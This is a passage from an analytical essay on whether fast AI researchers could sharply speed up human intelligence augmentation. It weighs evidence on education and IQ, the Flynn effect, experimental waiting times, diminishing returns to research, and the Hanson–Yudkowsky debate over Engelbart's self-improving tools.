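Education is the best-documented way to raise intelligence. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined results from 42 datasets covering 615,812 people and estimated that an extra year of education adds roughly 1 to 5 IQ points. They called education the most consistent, robust and durable method yet identified.

The range is wide because the studies used different methods to account for the tendency of more intelligent children to stay in school longer. Some compared people's scores before and after their education, adjusting for the earlier score, and found gains of about 1.2 points per year. Others relied on laws that forced children to stay in school longer, and found about 2.1 points. In the 1960s, for example, Norwegian municipalities added two years of compulsory school at different times, and the scores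 of young men called up for military service suggested a gain of 3.7 points per year. The remaining studies compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school. They found 5.2 points, though part of that may reflect practice with the material on the test. Gains were 6.2 points on tests of subjects that schools teach directly and 3.8 on other tests.

It is less certain how long the gains last. In the studies that adjusted for earlier scores, the benefit of an extra year shrank from about 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83. In the studies of changes in the law, the benefit showed no significant decline, even among people in their early seventies. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that followed the children on either side of the starting date into adulthood, so there is least evidence of a lasting gain for the largest estimate.

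Newer work has mostly made the effect of further years of schooling look smaller. When Eriksson and colleagues allowed for errors in the childhood test and for the crudeness of the adult one, they lowered their estimate for higher education to 0.4 points a year, with somewhat more of the gain in the first two years. Stites, Amin and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Effects of Schooling on Memory at Older Ages*, estimated that an extra grade of school raises memory scores in later life by at most 0.12 SD in China, equivalent to less than 2 IQ points. For children, the effect still looks substantial. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence, but neither lessens nor widens the impacts*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that two years of school mattered more for their scores than differences in family circumstances.

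It is unclear whether schooling improves the mind in general or teaches a set of useful skills. Most of the studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined measured particular abilities, so their results can't distinguish between the two. *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, a natural experiment with thousands of people, found that extra schooling made no lasting difference to brain structure. Schooling could still have changed the brain in ways that structural scans do not detect.

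We can't simply multiply the yearly gain by twenty, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains from successive years add up, and they expected them to level off eventually. Dietrichson, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) also note in *On the mechanisms of intervention effect fade-out* that the effects of special preschool and school programmes typically fade over time. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggested that the effects of ordinary education may last longer because it leads people into more demanding jobs, where they keep using what they learned.

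### Other ways of raising scores

Too little iodine before birth or in early childhood can impair a developing brain, and so can exposure to lead. Correcting either problem can protect a great many children, but the benefit can't exceed the harm it prevents. Extra iodine doesn't turn a child who already gets enough into a genius. These measures bring people closer to what human brains can ordinarily do, and they give little reason to expect gains beyond that.

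Brain-training games, stimulant drugs and weak electrical currents applied to the scalp are more like augmentation, since healthy adults can use them. If Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's verdict on education was right, none of the three had an equally consistent and durable record by 2018. Each also needs a different test. People who practise a memory game will get better at it, so the gain has to show up in tasks they haven't practised. A stimulant may help a tired person stay alert without improving how well they reason when rested, and its direct effect ends when the drug wears off. Electrical stimulation has to work better than a sham version, in which the volunteer wears the same equipment but receives no effective current, and the benefit has to outlast the session.

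### A century of rising scores

The largest gain on record is the Flynn effect, the unplanned rise in average intelligence test scores through most of the twentieth century. Pietschnig and Voracek combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013, and found an average rise of 2.8 IQ points a decade, or about 2 standard deviations over the whole period.

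The rise was uneven. Scores on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar problems rose by 4.1 points a decade, while scores on tests of knowledge and vocabulary rose by 2.1. Gains were rapid between the world wars and much slower during the Second World War. From 1987 to 2011, scores on knowledge tests barely rose, gaining 0.4 points a decade.

Researchers have proposed many causes for the rise in scores, including better education, smaller families and greater familiarity with tests. Falling blood lead levels are another candidate, because American scores rose as lead levels fell. But if lead were the main cause, the largest gains should have followed its removal from petrol and paint, whereas Pietschnig and Voracek found that gains shrank in recent decades.

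More recent studies disagree even about whether scores are rising or falling. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) describes stagnation and reversals in several countries. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) found that scores on reasoning with figures fell by about 5 points between 2012 and 2022. The broadest recent analysis, *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, covers more than 3,000 changes in test scores from 1909 to 2025. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30, depending on the ability.

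It also cautions that tests don't always measure the same thing in different generations, which limits what we can conclude from comparing scores. If the gain of 2.8 points a decade were a rise in intelligence in the ordinary sense, the average person in 1909 would have had an IQ of about 71 by 2013 standards, which few people would believe. SHARE's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation*, a summary of research published in 2026, reports that later generations of older Europeans did better in particular skills but did not seem to have gained in general intelligence.

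### Could existing trends be enough?

The economist Robin Hanson thought we might reach superintelligence through existing trends. In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), his reply to Chalmers, he argued that we should expect vastly greater mental capacities within a few centuries if we extend historical trends. He pointed to IQ scores rising by 3 points a decade, and to machines improving faster still. The growth of human societies has also sped up. By his figures, the population of foragers doubled about every hundred thousand years and that of farmers about every thousand, while the modern world economy doubles about every fifteen years. Another change of that size would bring doublings every few months. If that happened, he thought centuries of improvement like the Flynn effect might be enough to put our descendants as far above us as we are above mice.

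Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored how long this would take. At 3 points a decade, people would gain 90 points in 300 years. That might make them more intelligent than anyone alive today, but it would not put them as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse. He allowed that economic and cultural growth might be more powerful, but Hanson's example of an increase that large had taken about 100,000 years. Chalmers saw no argument for expecting another within a few centuries.

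Chalmers has the stronger argument about individual minds. Ninety points is 6 SDs, so an average person three centuries from now would match about one person in a billion today. That would be astonishing, but it is still within the present human range, and the recent record makes even 90 points look optimistic. Hanson is more convincing when he says that the ability of a whole civilisation matters most. Together we can already do many things that our ancestors could not have imagined. But much of that ability lies in tools, institutions and machines, so it could keep growing for centuries without making any person much more intelligent.

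### When the earlier rate is near zero

The Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over time, gives a rough standard for a leap in average human ability. Scores rise by 2.8 points a decade at this rate, so a treatment that suddenly raised everyone's score by 15 points would equal about 54 years of progress. It would need to add about 28 points, or 100 years of progress, to pass AI Impacts' threshold for a large jump.

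The standard becomes misleading when progress slows, because small gains then equal many years of progress. At the rate knowledge scores rose between 1987 and 2011, a gain of 4 points equals a century of progress, and 15 points equals 375 years. If the earlier rate is zero, any gain equals an infinite number of years, and if scores have been falling, the formula gives no sensible answer. Deliberate enhancement of healthy adults may be close to a zero rate, since it has produced almost nothing lasting, and almost any lasting success would therefore look revolutionary.

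In an example from outside medicine, AI Impacts calculated that the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of its time, because the record for the tallest structure had risen so slowly since the pyramids. Yet the tower was less than twice as tall as the Washington Monument, completed five years earlier. It was only 54 years ahead when compared with the tallest structures still standing at each date instead of the tallest ever built.

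A pill that permanently added 4 IQ points could therefore count as a large discontinuous gain, even though it would only raise a person of average intelligence to an IQ of 104. Another century of the Flynn effect at its old rate would add 28 points without a jump. Any claim that fast AI researchers have transformed augmentation needs to include both the size of the jump, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, and the level people have reached, because only the level shows how close they are to superintelligence.

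## What sets the rate of progress

Premise 2 is that a shortage of thinking is the main limit on progress in augmentation. If so, a sudden supply of fast AI researchers could bring a century of progress in a year. But if progress depends mostly on slow experiments, or if each improvement is much harder to find than the last, a thousand times as much thinking might achieve little. AI research faces the same two obstacles, so one account of progress can cover both routes.

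### Effort and recalcitrance

Bostrom put the basic idea into a formula in *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the book, defines recalcitrance as how hard the system is to improve. We can measure it as the effort needed for each further unit of improvement. Suppose 1,000 researchers are working on a treatment to raise intelligence, and each extra IQ point takes 500 researcher-years. They will gain two points a year. If the easy improvements run out and each point now takes 2,000 researcher-years, the same team will gain half a point a year, and it would have to grow to 4,000 people to get back to two.

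The formula is close to true by definition, because recalcitrance is whatever relates effort to result. It is useful mainly for showing what people disagree about. Bostrom considered whether human-level AI might lead to superintelligence over decades or centuries, months or years, or minutes to days, and he took the two faster speeds seriously. Katja Grace, who wrote the guide, found his case for speed weak. In *Superintelligence 6*, she pointed out that he expected low recalcitrance in AI mainly because there was hardware and content that AI systems had not yet used. These could help only once, and developers had probably used them up already. His argument therefore depended on a huge increase in effort, first as people rushed to join the project and then as the system took over its own improvement.

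The argument for a leap in augmentation also relies on a huge increase in effort, since fast AIs don't make the brain any simpler. Two doubts about Bostrom's argument therefore apply to it too. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, noted that Grace had found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between a technology's funding and its later rate of progress. He also quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that AI might hit a wall of rapidly growing complexity. Bengio thought human intelligence might face the same wall, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their larger brains.

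Bostrom did not intend his equations as forecasts. One of his curves reaches infinite intelligence after 18 months, and MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes his warning that its assumption of constant recalcitrance would fail near the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". The formula also implies that a thousand times the effort brings a thousand times the progress if recalcitrance stays the same. This is a more immediate problem for research on brains, because much of research consists of waiting.

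### Thinking time and waiting time

Suppose a research cycle, from having an idea to knowing whether it worked, involves a thinking time *t* and a waiting time *w*. Thinking includes reading, planning and analysing results. Waiting includes anything that faster thinking doesn't shorten, such as growth, healing or computer runs. If AIs think *s* times as fast as people, then:

cycle time = *t* ÷ *s* + *w*

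A hypothetical brain study that requires four years of thinking and six years of waiting would take people ten years. AIs that think 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about a day and a half, but they would still have to wait six years, so they would complete the study in 6.004 years, only 1.7 times faster than people.

A hypothetical software study takes people 60 days, with 40 days of thinking and 20 days of computer runs. AIs that think 1,000 times faster still have to wait 20 days for the runs, so they need 20.04 days in total and finish the study only about three times as fast.

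Even infinitely fast AIs couldn't do noticeably better in either case, because the greatest possible speedup is the original cycle time divided by the waiting time. Most of the benefit comes from the first modest increase in speed. AIs that think only ten times faster than people would finish the brain study in 6.4 years, and thinking 1,000 times faster would save less than five more months. To complete the ten-year study a hundred times faster, the faster AIs would have to reduce the waiting to about five weeks.

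Over thirty years, a speedup of 1.7 takes the brain researchers from three studies in a row to about five, and a speedup of 3 takes the software researchers from about 180 to nearly 550. When each study has to build on the last, the software researchers get more than a hundred times as many chances to learn from their mistakes, a much larger difference than the one between the two speedups.

The first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky used to introduce the idea of self-sustaining growth, shows how much cycle time matters. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones. A small share of those appeared only after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them, so its intensity doubled every two minutes. If the neutrons that appear immediately had reached 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is 1,200 times faster with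 the same gain per cycle.

Running a thousand brain studies in parallel would not solve this problem, because the results would all arrive six years later and no study could build on another's findings.

### Making the wait shorter

The waiting time depends partly on how well researchers choose their experiments. Suppose there are 16 possible explanations of why a treatment works, and each experiment takes six months. Testing the explanations one at a time could take 15 experiments, or seven and a half years. If each experiment could rule out half of the remaining explanations, four experiments, or two years, would be enough. In the invented brain study, faster thinking alone could not remove the six years of waiting. If AIs found a way to cut the waiting to two years, the study would take 2.004 years, five times faster than people could do it.

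According to *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), AI could help where physical experiments limit the rate of progress. It can compare past results with competing hypotheses on a scale no individual could match, then propose experiments that distinguish between those hypotheses. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) adds that a simulation may deserve priority if it determines the direction of much later work, even when its own result is of little interest. In *Google on how AI will extend researchers* (Buntz, 2025), Annalisa Pawlosky, a scientist on a Google team that builds AI research assistants, says the constraint is already starting to move from running experiments to choosing them.

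However, choosing well is a skill, and people learn skills from feedback. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviewed research on human experts. Weather forecasters and chess masters become very good because they face similar tasks repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts and clinical psychologists generally lack this kind of practice and feedback, and experienced people in such fields may be little better than beginners. A scientist who waits six years for each result would get only six or seven results to learn from in a forty-year career. A fast AI would have to wait just as long for each result, though it could also study everyone else's.

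Small errors in a simulation grow as it runs further into the future, and Sotala noted that forecasting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. For example, a simulated brain is of limited use for predicting a drug's effect over ten years if nobody has measured the relevant variables.

Sotala nevertheless thought that AI could improve substantially on human judgement, and he had some evidence that people are well short of the limits. In a forecasting contest on world events, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead, even though most of the questions were outside their expertise. Better judgement could spare augmentation researchers many failed experiments, but they would still need to run some experiments.

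### A growing pile of untested ideas

If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, untested ideas should pile up, and there is some evidence that they have. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Most of that time went back into research. Yet about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

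The survey measured impressions, and Hall cautions in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that recruiting through online panels may have oversampled frequent AI users. Codreanu and colleagues did not assess the quality of the untested ideas. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in an interview that many of them seemed worth considering.

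A backlog of good ideas has some value. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a year and AI increases its supply from ten to fifteen, it can drop the five least promising. How much this helps depends on how well the researchers can rank the ideas. They may also rank too cautiously, since about half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

Checking the AI's output uses up part of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of that time checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. In mathematics, checking means going through a proof. In biology, it can mean running an experiment, such as making a protein and testing it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that physical automated laboratories are mostly limited to some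 kinds of chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

Fields that work entirely on computers should therefore gain the most. Hermle, Jones and Althoff (2026), in Anthropic's *AI for Scientific Discovery*, combined records of about 207,000 research sessions with an economic model. In their scenarios, current AI roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every step that isn't physical raises it at most 15- or 16-fold. They present these numbers as consequences of their assumptions, not forecasts. If output followed the waiting-time formula, a 15-fold limit would mean that about 7% of the original work could not be sped up.

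In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish research tasks faster. This optimism is not surprising, since everyone they studied was enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Liao and colleagues also warned that gains in some tasks may do little for science overall if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

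### When ideas get harder to find

Waiting is only one reason why more effort may bring less progress than expected. Researchers can also get in one another's way, or run out of easy ideas. Economists describe both effects with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, note that others have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine. In slightly different notation, it is:

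g = k L^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of ability, g is its growth rate as a proportion of that level, L is the amount of research effort, and k is a constant.

The exponent λ represents crowding, as it did for teams of AI agents. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only about 52%.

The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as ability rises. If β is zero, they don't get harder. If β is 0.5, each doubling of ability cuts the growth rate by about 29%, and if β is 1, each doubling halves it. In Bostrom's terms, L^λ is the useful effort, and A^β ÷ k is the recalcitrance of each further percentage gain.

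Suppose research effort stays fixed, β is 1 and ability is growing at 8% a year. Once ability has doubled, it will grow at 4% a year, and after another doubling at 2%. It rises by the same absolute amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Percentage growth slows as ability rises whenever β is above zero, but it slows less when β is smaller.

The outcome may be very different if effort (L) rises in proportion to ability (A). The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal and slows down if λ is smaller.

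Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of ability takes ten years. If β is 0.3, the second takes about eight years and the third less than seven. If β is 0.6, every doubling takes ten years. If β is 0.9, the second takes about 12 years and the third about 15. Solomonoff's series of ever-faster processors is an extreme case in which λ is 1 and β is zero.

Yudkowsky named three similar outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each round of improvement returns too little to sustain the next. In an "intelligence combustion", returns are just sufficient, and AI speeds up growth gradually, much as earlier technology did. In an "intelligence explosion", returns are well above that level and arrive quickly. The outcome depends on whether better minds supply more research effort, as well as on λ and β.

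Jones's equation leaves out waiting time, so it can greatly overestimate how much fast AIs would speed up progress. With λ at 0.6, a thousand times the effort makes growth about 63 times faster. In the invented brain study, the same AIs could speed up the work only 1.7 times, regardless of how much effort they represented. The waiting-time formula is a better guide when each experiment must wait for the last. Jones's equation describes progress more accurately when laboratories, computers and volunteers grow along with the number of researchers.

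### How quickly difficulty has risen

The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found that ideas were getting harder to find in every other area they studied.

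The chip figure gives a rough estimate of β. If density doubled about twenty times over the period, it rose about a million-fold. Density grew at a steady rate while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so the extra researchers must have only offset the extra difficulty. Each doubling therefore needed about 16% more researchers than the one before. This makes β about a fifth of λ, low enough that growth would have accelerated strongly if research effort had risen in proportion to chip density.

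The economy as a whole looks less promising. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* summarises Bloom and colleagues' finding that investment in research has been growing fast while economic growth has been constant at best. Erdil and colleagues explain that, in the long run, the growth rate of output divided by that of research effort equals λ ÷ β. For example, if effort grew at 4% a year and productivity at 1%, β would be four times λ. Growth would then slow even if effort rose in proportion to productivity.

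Research may appear to be getting harder partly because the average researcher has become less able. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find* disputes that the cause is ideas becoming harder to find. *A golden age of science is coming* quotes a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, which estimated that the expansion of American research had lowered the average ability of researchers by between 37% and 53%, because the most able people tend to enter research first. If the average chip researcher had become half as effective, 18 times as many researchers would supply only nine times as much effective research, and the estimate of β would fall from about a fifth of λ to about a sixth. Adding copies of an AI would not lower average ability in this way, because all the copies would be equally able.

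Research across many fields suggests that crowding may matter more than rising difficulty. Erdil and colleagues describe two reviews by Neves and Sequeira that combined estimates from earlier studies. One found only weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows, and the other found fairly strongly diminishing returns from adding research effort at any one time. These estimates are uncertain, partly because they depend on which researchers are counted. For example, someone studying chess programs could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The first group can grow much faster in a new field because it starts from a smaller base. Progress may also come from inputs that weren't counted, such as more computing power for experiments. Erdil and colleagues found that including a measure of research effort often did not significantly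 improve the equation's fit to the data.

The value of β also depends on the scale we use. If we count doublings of chip density instead of using density itself, the same history gives a β of about 2 when λ is 1, rather than about 0.2. Therefore, unless the scale is one where research effort rises in proportion to ability, comparing λ with β doesn't show whether growth will accelerate.

Unlike estimates for AI software, estimates for augmentation can't draw on a measurable record of progress, because deliberate enhancement has produced too few lasting gains to show whether each is harder to find than the last. Evolution offers only a loose hint. Yudkowsky pointed out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder for evolution to find. He called this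 comparison "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection over a very long time is also little guide to how hard it would be for a surgeon or geneticist to improve a living person.

### Seven possible bottlenecks

After a workshop on intelligence explosions, the futurist Anders Sandberg asked an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence can increase itself. He suggested seven possibilities: economic growth, the availability of investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware supply, bandwidth, and delays due to the speed of light. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) argued in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* that none of these was likely to prevent an explosion.

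Loosemore and Goertzel argued that once an AI could do the work of an expert AI researcher, companies and governments would compete to fund it, whatever the state of the economy. They admitted that investment in such AI was weak when they wrote, but expected it to recover, and it did.

Loosemore and Goertzel took hardware limits more seriously. If the first such AI needed a top supercomputer, its owners could perhaps build hundreds of copies with a massive effort, but probably not a million within a couple of years. Loosemore and Goertzel thought this would slow progress only at first, because hardware would become cheaper and the AIs would help to improve it. They also argued that signals in the brain travel so slowly that engineers could speed up a brain-like design about a thousand times before bandwidth or the speed of light became a serious limit.

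Empirical information is the most important bottleneck for augmentation. Loosemore and Goertzel accepted that some experiments might be impossible to speed up, but they thought others may look slow only because nobody has found a faster alternative. For example, instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, an AI might devise a tiny experiment that provides the same information sooner.

They also argued that it would be a strange coincidence if science were limited by both the supply of good scientists and the speed of experiments at the same time. Laboratories are short of good scientists, so there are probably faster experimental methods that nobody has had time to invent. Companies complain that researchers are scarce and expensive, they wrote, but "do not complain that nature is just too slow".

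This argument gives a convincing reason to expect some faster methods, but it doesn't show how much faster they would be. It also makes the coincidence look stranger than it is. A sensible laboratory divides its budget between people and equipment so that neither is obviously in shorter supply. If the cost of thinking suddenly falls sharply, experiments will soon become the main constraint, even if nobody complained about them before. The scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed seem to be at the start of this change.

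Some delays are particularly hard to shorten. Suppose researchers want to know whether a treatment in infancy raises adult intelligence. A test at age two would save many years if it reliably predicted adult intelligence. But researchers would first have to confirm that the test still works for treated children, which would mean waiting for at least one group of them to grow up. Records of untreated people would help researchers design the test but could not fully replace this check.

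Loosemore and Goertzel also defended a weaker claim than the word "explosion" suggests. They meant an increase to between 100 and 1,000 times human intelligence, and would have counted it as an explosion even if it took a century. They wrote that an AI at the upper end of this range might bring a thousand years of new science and technology in one year, provided that the speed of physical experiments did not become a significant factor. The dispute over brain research is about whether that condition holds.

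On software complexity, they argued that an AI unable to understand its own software well enough to improve it could move to faster hardware instead. Researchers trying to augment human intelligence would not have this option if they could not understand the brain well enough to improve it, because nobody knows how to make human neurons run a thousand times faster.

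## Whether an improvement helps the researchers who made it

Premise 4 is that each gain helps researchers find the next. This hardly needs an argument in Good's loop, because a machine that designs a better machine has made a better designer. The premise does need an argument when AIs work on human brains, because success would make some people more intelligent without making the AIs any better at the research.

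### Who gets better

Suppose AIs do 99% of the work in a research programme and people do the other 1%. A discovery that doubles the AIs' productivity lets the programme do 99% more work, while one that doubles the people's productivity adds only 1%. The people would have to become a hundred times as productive to match the gain from better AIs.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI improving AI, describes how the stronger loop could work. In one model it discusses, the supply of AI labour equals the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. If AIs learn to run on half the computing power, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, who then look for the next saving. Research effort rises with every success, so progress can accelerate even though ideas get harder to find. Human intelligence does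 not appear in this calculation, so raising it does not change the AIs' research effort. With fixed effort, progress slows as the easy ideas run out.

The model is conservative in that it measures only efficiency, so it describes a growing number of equally able researchers. AIs that could also make themselves more intelligent might improve faster.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also highlights the generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes. Some models of AI progress reach infinity by a definite date. The paper shows that this requires the rounds to shrink towards zero length, so it can't happen if every round takes equally long, however quickly the improvements grow. AI developers can at least try to shorten their rounds, but a loop that runs through enhanced people is harder to shorten. If an enhancement works only on embryos, each round takes about 25 years,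 because the child has to grow up and train as a scientist, so a century has room for only four rounds.

Work on the brain could still help the AIs indirectly. A discovery about how people reason might suggest a better design for an AI, much as Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to require a better understanding of human thought. The better AIs would then produce the next gain sooner, even if nobody used the discovery to enhance a person.

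Engelbart's project is a useful test of how much people themselves can add to research when they are better equipped, because he designed it from the start as a loop in which the researchers' improvements would help them make further ones.

### Engelbart's attempt to build the loop

In a passage of his 1962 report, quoted by Nielsen (2015) in notes for a discussion group, Engelbart described a way of life in which hunches and trial and error exist alongside powerful concepts and electronic aids. He did not want to collect "isolated clever tricks". Nielsen illustrates the idea with multiplication. Most people can't work out 427 × 784 in their heads, but with pencil and paper they soon get 334,768. Their brains haven't changed, but they can now write down the intermediate results and deal with them one at a time. Engelbart thought of the computer as a far more powerful way of handling symbols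 outside the head.

He also had reason to expect large effects from small changes, because people build complicated skills out of simpler ones, and improving a basic ability can improve every skill that depends on it. Nielsen's example is Scrivener, a program for writers that keeps research notes separate from the draft. A disciplined writer could do this by hand, but Nielsen thinks that making it automatic changes the whole process of writing. Designing tools is also a complicated skill, so if better tools improve it in the same way, toolmakers should get better at making more tools.

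Engelbart led a skilled team that pursued this plan for many years. In 1968 he demonstrated the team's work to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He showed the computer mouse in public for the first time, along with interactive text, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked text that later became the basis of the web. Despite this strong start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its inventions eventually spread around the world but never gave the team a runaway advantage.

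### Why the loop stayed slow

Engelbart's failure to pull ahead became a test case in 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether AI could improve itself very quickly (*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, 2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. The company keeps its improvements private and uses each to develop the next, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson thought that at most three bursts of mutual improvement in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

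Engelbart never claimed that his team could take over the world, but Hanson thought he had come closer than anyone to carrying out such a plan. Engelbart had understood what computers could do long before most people, and had the right kind of team. Yet his tools did not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson questioned why we should expect runaway improvement from a small team of AIs when it had not happened in such a favourable case.

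Hanson argued in *Friendly Teams* that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tool. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even after travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern tools.

Yudkowsky answered that the loop had been too weak, like a reactor in which each neutron leads on average to less than one more. His example of a weak loop was an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form that runs faster. Suppose running it on its own code makes it 20% faster, and it uses the time saved to look for further speedups. The total gain rises to 24%, then to 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

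Yudkowsky's post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" argued that better office tools behave in much the same way. Engelbart had praised the ease of rearranging text on a computer, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was an advance over the typewriter. But most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens in parts of the brain we can't observe or adjust. If Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the work went into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. The same would be true of inventing new software.

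Yudkowsky also thought that Engelbart had imagined users like himself. Forty-three people at Microsoft contributed to the shutdown menu in Windows Vista over more than a year. Good tools had not made them as capable as Engelbart, and the result was unimpressive.

A further problem, Yudkowsky argued, is that a private team is too small to compete with the outside world. If a 50% rise in productivity leads to another 10% and then another 1%, the team ends up about 67% more productive, but the outside world has a thousand times as many brains. The team also depends on that world for most of its progress. If it creates only 1% of the advances it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%.

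Hanson objected to the low estimates. Before Yudkowsky wrote the longer post, Hanson had asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10% more productive than one without them, even at creating better computer tools. He also asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to the mind's own architecture, arguing that any innovation that lets people deliberately change something new makes it easier to improve everything else.

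Yudkowsky replied that a gain counts towards the loop only if it goes into making better tools. Many offices could become 50% more productive without anyone designing a better computer. Some programmers still strongly preferred Emacs, a text editor from before the mouse became common, and he doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

His distinction is sound, though the figures are guesses. He admitted to reading heavily between the lines of a single paper, and Hanson was probably right that 10% is far too low for many kinds of work. The two explanations also overlap, because the thousands of small insights that Hanson thought essential are the outside labour that Engelbart could not automate. He and Hanson mainly disagreed about whether AIs could replace the outside community. OpenAI's run with about 10,000 agents shows that a company can now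 assemble something like a community of its own, although copies of one model are less varied than the world's programmers.

Yudkowsky's diagnosis counts less against biological enhancement than against Engelbart's programme. He thought that no existing software could turn an average user into an Engelbart, and that doing so would probably require rewiring the brain directly. He joked that things would have been very different if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point. An enhancement that raised intelligence in a similar way would improve the hidden part of the work, but it would speed up the next discovery only if the enhanced people did much of the research.

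### What the whole computer industry did

An obvious objection to both men is that Engelbart's loop did eventually work, but on a much larger scale than one team. Engineers use computers to design better computers, and programmers use software to write better software. According to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Engineers couldn't have designed modern chips by hand and needed each generation of computers to make the next, so the feedback was much stronger than the example of cutting and pasting text suggests.

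Still, chip companies could not keep up the pace with the tools alone and needed about 18 times as many researchers. If computers had been doing most of the work of designing computers, the industry would not have needed to hire so heavily. Yudkowsky accepted that the industry had produced many chains of improvement, and that the computer mouse had in a sense taken over the world, but it did so through "a broad slow cascade" that became part of ordinary economic growth.

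The history also supports Hanson on who benefits, since no company or country used an early lead in computing to leave everyone else behind. "Dreams of Autarky", a 1999 essay that Hanson quoted during the debate, argues that people who write about the future expect far too much self-sufficiency. Modern innovation in any one place depends on advances made everywhere else. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but less so than groups that trade with the rest of the world.

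AIs that did all their own software research would avoid Engelbart's main difficulty, the need for outside thinkers, but they would still depend on other people's chips and electricity. Yudkowsky similarly guessed that someone who received a modern computer in 1950 could not have used it to take over the world, because computing relies on a supply chain of chip factories.

Computing is relevant to premise 4 because its tools have helped people make better tools for half a century or more. The gains were enormous, but they accumulated through the work of millions of people, and each round of improvement still took a lot of new human effort.

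### Whether more intelligence means better designs

Even when the researchers themselves improve, greater intelligence might not make them much better at research. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that it does. He stated it more exactly in his reply to critics: among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. He suspected that the success of his whole argument might depend largely on the thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had concentrated on it.

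The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as at least a certain size, which rules out such a series. This definition answers the logical objection but doesn't show that steps of that size will always be available. Chalmers expected them to be because he thought more intelligent systems would keep finding new methods rather than depend on extending a single one.

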